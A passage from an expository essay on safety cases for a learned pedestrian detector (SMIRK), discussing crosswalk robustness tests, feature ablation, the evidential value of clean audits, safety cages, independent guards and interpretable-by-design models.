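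The detector missed 165 of the 1,031 people who were partly outside the camera's view, or 16%, a weakness that the average did not show. The total number of misses within 50 metres was also 165, so nearly all the close misses were probably people at the edge of the image. The engineers could see this because they had decided beforehand to measure that group separately. None of their groups was based on the background, and the simulated background hardly varied anyway, apart from moving clouds.

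The detector had also learned a broader category than "person". It could tell people from simple shapes only after the developers added images of cylinders to its training data, and it still mistook some cones and pyramids for pedestrians. On roads where almost nothing else appears, an upright object is nearly always a person. This spurious correlation is much like the one with crosswalks, and the team exposed it by placing odd shapes on the road.

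### Adding a claim about crosswalks

If developers extended SMIRK to town streets, some of which have crosswalks, they would need a new robustness requirement that the detector find pedestrians whether or not a crosswalk is present. Reviewers set a precedent for this when they added the requirements about size and appearance during a formal inspection.

The claim "detection does not depend on the crosswalk" is too vague to test and arguably too strict, since stripes are legitimate weak evidence for a person. A better claim would be that removing the crosswalk raises the miss rate within 50 metres by no more than one percentage point. This allows the detector to use the stripes but not to rely on them heavily.

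The requirement would join the other robustness requirements, and the verification stage would have to show that the detector meets it. SMIRK's verification argument relies entirely on testing, because Borg and colleagues considered formal methods too immature for a network this complex. Test results would fit into this argument without changing it. An internal analysis would need a separate branch, with its own justification that the method works. The analysis could enter more easily at the requirements stage, as the reason for adding the requirement.

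The behavioural evidence would come from pairs of simulated scenes that are identical except that one has the crosswalk and the other doesn't. SMIRK's scripts define 616 scenarios for each pedestrian figure, with different speeds, angles and distances, and reserve three figures for verification, which gives 1,848 pairs. If removing the crosswalk never makes the detector miss a person it had found, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such misses below about 0.16%. Strictly, the rule requires a random sample of driving situations, but these scenarios form a regular grid. The developers should also repeat the comparison on photographs with the stripes edited out.

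For the internal evidence, analysts would search several dictionaries for every feature that responds to crosswalks and switch them all off together. They would compare the result with the effect of switching off an equal number of other features of similar strength. They could also activate the crosswalk features while the system processes images of plain streets, and check whether it detects pedestrians who are not there.

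The result should be reported as the number of pedestrians the system no longer detects, because an average change in confidence score doesn't show how many detections were lost. SMIRK accepts a detection when the score is above 0.448. If switching off the features lowers every score by 0.1, a nearby adult's score might fall from 0.90 to 0.80, which still counts as a detection, while a distant child's falls from 0.50 to 0.40, which does not.

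The paired tests are simple, but they cover only crosswalks. An internal analysis might show that the feature responds to any row of pale bars, including sunlight through a fence, and the engineers would then know to test those patterns too.

### What would defeat the claim

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim, or the argument for it, a defeater. An assessor reviewing the crosswalk claim should consider at least these:

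| Defeater | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| The detector misses more people where there are no stripes | Paired scenes and edited photographs |
| Features outside the ablated group carry the same information | Erase the stripes from the image and see whether the score falls further |
| The dictionary has no good feature for crosswalks | Measure how well it reconstructs the patches that contain them |
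| The ablation acts through a pathway that ordinary images never use | Compare its effect with that of an edited image |
| Simulated crosswalks don't look enough like real ones | Repeat the tests on photographs from the intended streets |
| The network in the car differs from the one analysed | Repeat the analysis after retraining or compression |

The first would refute the claim itself, while the others only remove some of the reasons for believing it. For example, if the analysts ablated an incomplete set of features and saw no effect, the detector might still pass every paired test.

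If ablation has a large effect but removing real stripes has none, the detector should be judged against the requirement using the paired scenes, because they measure the behaviour that the requirement describes. The developers would still have to explain the ablation result, which may indicate a dormant pathway or a cue that resembles a crosswalk.

### What a clean audit is worth

The crosswalk claim concerns a flaw that somebody already suspects. A developer may also want to argue that analysts went through the whole network and found nothing wrong. The value of that argument depends on two error rates. Let d be the chance that the audit raises an alarm on a network with a serious flaw, and f the chance that it raises one on a sound network. A flawed network then passes with probability 1 − d and a sound one with probability 1 − f, so

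odds of a flaw after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

Suppose an assessor initially sees a 20% chance of a serious flaw, which is odds of 0.25. If f is 0.1 and d is 0.5, a clean audit multiplies the odds by 0.56. The new odds are 0.14, or a probability of about 12%. The result for other values of d, with f still 0.1, is as follows:

| Chance of an alarm if there is a flaw (d) | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit | Probability of a flaw after an alarm |
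|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 12% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 5.3% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 1.4% | 70% |

In the first row, the audit is equally likely to raise an alarm on a flawed and a sound network, so the assessor learns nothing from its result. With d at 0.5, a clean result is weak evidence of safety, but an alarm nearly triples the probability of a flaw. Unlike a clean result, an alarm also gives engineers something to test.

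Nobody knows d for the flaws that matter, because researchers can measure it only on planted ones. If a method found all 30 of 30 planted flaws, the 95% lower limit on d would be about 0.9 for flaws of that kind, enough to reduce the 20% to 2.7%. But the flaws in the car may be of another kind, because experimenters plant only cues they can think of, and the training they use to plant a cue often makes the network depend on it unusually strongly.

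A single average for d can also hide a blind spot. For example, a method might raise an alarm on 95% of one half of all serious flaws but be unable to detect the other half, so that its alarm rate for them is the same 10% as for sound networks. The average d is then 0.525, and one clean audit reduces the probability of a flaw from 20% to 11.7%. A second clean audit reduces it only to 11.1%, because about 95% of the flaws that survive the first audit are invisible to the second as well. An assessor who treated the second audit as independent evidence would calculate 6.5%. A method with different blind spots would provide better evidence than a repeat audit.

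Even a reliable probability of a flaw would not give the rate of harm that an acceptance criterion requires. The developer would also need to know how often cars meet the triggering condition, how often the network then fails, and how often a failure hurts someone. Suppose the flaw, if present, would cause one serious crash every 10 million miles. If the network has a 12% chance of having the flaw, the expected rate is 1.2 crashes per 100 million miles. But all the cars share the same network, so there is an 88% chance of no such crashes and a 12% chance of about ten per 100 million miles. For a flaw that nobody has identified, the crash rate is also unknown, and road testing can rule out only flaws that cause crashes relatively often.

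### Whether a safety case needs internal evidence

Some researchers think internal evidence should be compulsory. Valentin and colleagues say developers must show that a network separates task features from incidental ones before anyone can assure it. Dreyer and colleagues want engineers to understand a network's components as they understand the parts of an aircraft. The argument for requiring internal evidence is strongest when tests provide little evidence of their own. If a detector that recognises people and one that relies on stripes get the same test score, a safety case for either needs more evidence than that score.

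The better argument against making internal audits compulsory is that an audit with unknown error rates could do damage. Developers would learn to produce clean reports, and assessors might relax other demands because of very weak evidence. Another argument is that regulators approve medicines based on trials, even when nobody fully understands how the medicines work. But trials only detect harms common enough to appear in them, and the dispute here is about rarer harms.

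In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include mechanistic evidence among seven families of evidence for a safety case, alongside others such as empirical results, formal methods and field data. But they also say that no one can give a causal or mechanistic account of what happens inside a large neural network. If they are right, developers of large systems have little mechanistic evidence to offer. This may not apply to a detector the size of SMIRK's, which is far smaller than the generative AI systems Lee and colleagues mainly discuss.

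A more cautious position is that internal analysis helps to find hazards but cannot support the top claim of a safety case. Burton comes close to this position by treating introspective measures as a complement to other evidence. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) places explanation methods in a safety argument and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. The AMLAS condition that interpretability be linked to safety outcomes also fits this view.

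Tests, simulations and field data measure failures, which internal analysis does not, and an assessor can estimate their errors for the conditions they cover. Defenders of internal evidence can correctly answer that these methods aren't sufficient either, because test scores depend on the sample, simulations on the scenarios, and field data on the miles already driven.

The two camps would disagree in practice about a finding that tests can't confirm. Suppose analysts discover a feature that strongly suppresses the pedestrian score, but no available image activates it. Those who see internal analysis only as a source of test ideas would have no test to run. A careful developer would still record the feature as a potential functional insufficiency and look for inputs that activate it. It seems reasonable to delay a release because of such a finding, even if an audit that found no problems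 would not be enough to permit one.

### Independent guards and field data

Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby argue in a 2024 paper that critical components require a nearly complete understanding of their behaviour, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of them built and assured by conventional methods. Koopman has favoured a similar arrangement, in which a simple "checker" can overrule a complex "doer". Internal analysis is then optional, because the safety case depends mainly on the simpler systems and on indicators from the field.

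In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments about systems with learned components. According to Lee and colleagues, the templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, learned sensors and safety monitors.

SMIRK shows both the appeal and the drawbacks of guards. In two of its 25 system tests with pedestrians, the car hit the person despite detecting them at the first opportunity. Those pedestrians started only 15 and 20 metres away. No analysis of the detector could have prevented the collisions, but a lower speed might have.

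The safety cage had a mixed effect in the tests:

| Error | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 165 (0.18% of images) | 2,927 (3.2%) |

The cage removed 93% of the false detections but made misses nearly 18 times as frequent. The miss rate still met the 7% limit. Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object regardless of what later images show, so if it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, it can't correct the mistake.

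This happens because the cage can only block braking. The camera network can likewise override the radar, so none of these checks protects a pedestrian whom the network has missed. Borg and colleagues chose the design partly because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can hardly counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. That reasoning would not hold in a car without a driver.

A guard against missed detections could brake for any solid object in the car's path, whether or not the camera network recognised it. Radar or lidar can detect such objects without a learned model of what a person looks like, so the guard would not depend on the presence of a crosswalk. However, the car would also brake more often for harmless objects, and Uber suppressed emergency braking in Tempe because it feared such false alarms.

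The main difficulty for this approach is that the two components' failures may not be independent. If a detector and a guard each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If the guard also misses a tenth of the people the detector misses, both miss the same person once in 1,000 cases. Radar might detect a person in dark clothing whom a camera misses, but both could miss a person half hidden by a parked car. Two networks trained on the same images may share many more failures. Measuring the overlap takes a lot of data because shared misses are rare. Field indicators can provide such data, but only after the cars are on the road.

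### Networks that are interpretable by design

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Delseny and colleagues report a related point that a sufficiently complete causal model of a network could replace it.

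A result from 2022 shows what such models can offer an assessor. Dennis Wei and colleagues at IBM Research compared a model f with a reference model f₀ that people already regard as safe, and asked how far apart the two could ever be:

maximum deviation = the largest value of |f(x) − f₀(x)| over all permitted inputs x

For decision trees and for linear and additive models, a computer can efficiently calculate the exact largest difference between a new model's output and a trusted one's. Suppose a rule scores the urgency of braking from two inputs between 0 and 1: how close an object is (c) and how confident the detector is (s). The trusted rule is 0.7c + 0.3s and the new one is 0.5c + 0.6s, so the new score minus the trusted score is 0.3s − 0.2c. The largest difference is 0.3, for a distant object that the detector is sure about. The new rule scores a very close object 0.2 lower when the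 detector has no confidence in it.

This holds for every permitted input, including untested ones, and it identifies the worst case. Neither a test set nor a sparse dictionary can provide that. An engineer could look at the second extreme and decide that the new rule reacts too slowly to a nearby object the detector fails to recognise.

The approach is much harder to apply to camera images. Paterson and colleagues point out that a high-definition frame contains more than 6 million numbers, and pedestrians can't be detected from them with a simple formula. Delseny and colleagues describe linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems with many inputs. There is also no trusted reference for detecting pedestrians, and if a developer had one, they could use it in place of the learned system.

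Interpretable models are more practical later in the pipeline, where the input is a short list of objects with positions and speeds. The braking rule above and the simple rules in SMIRK's safety cage are examples. An assessor could verify such a component completely, but not the perception network that supplies its list of objects.
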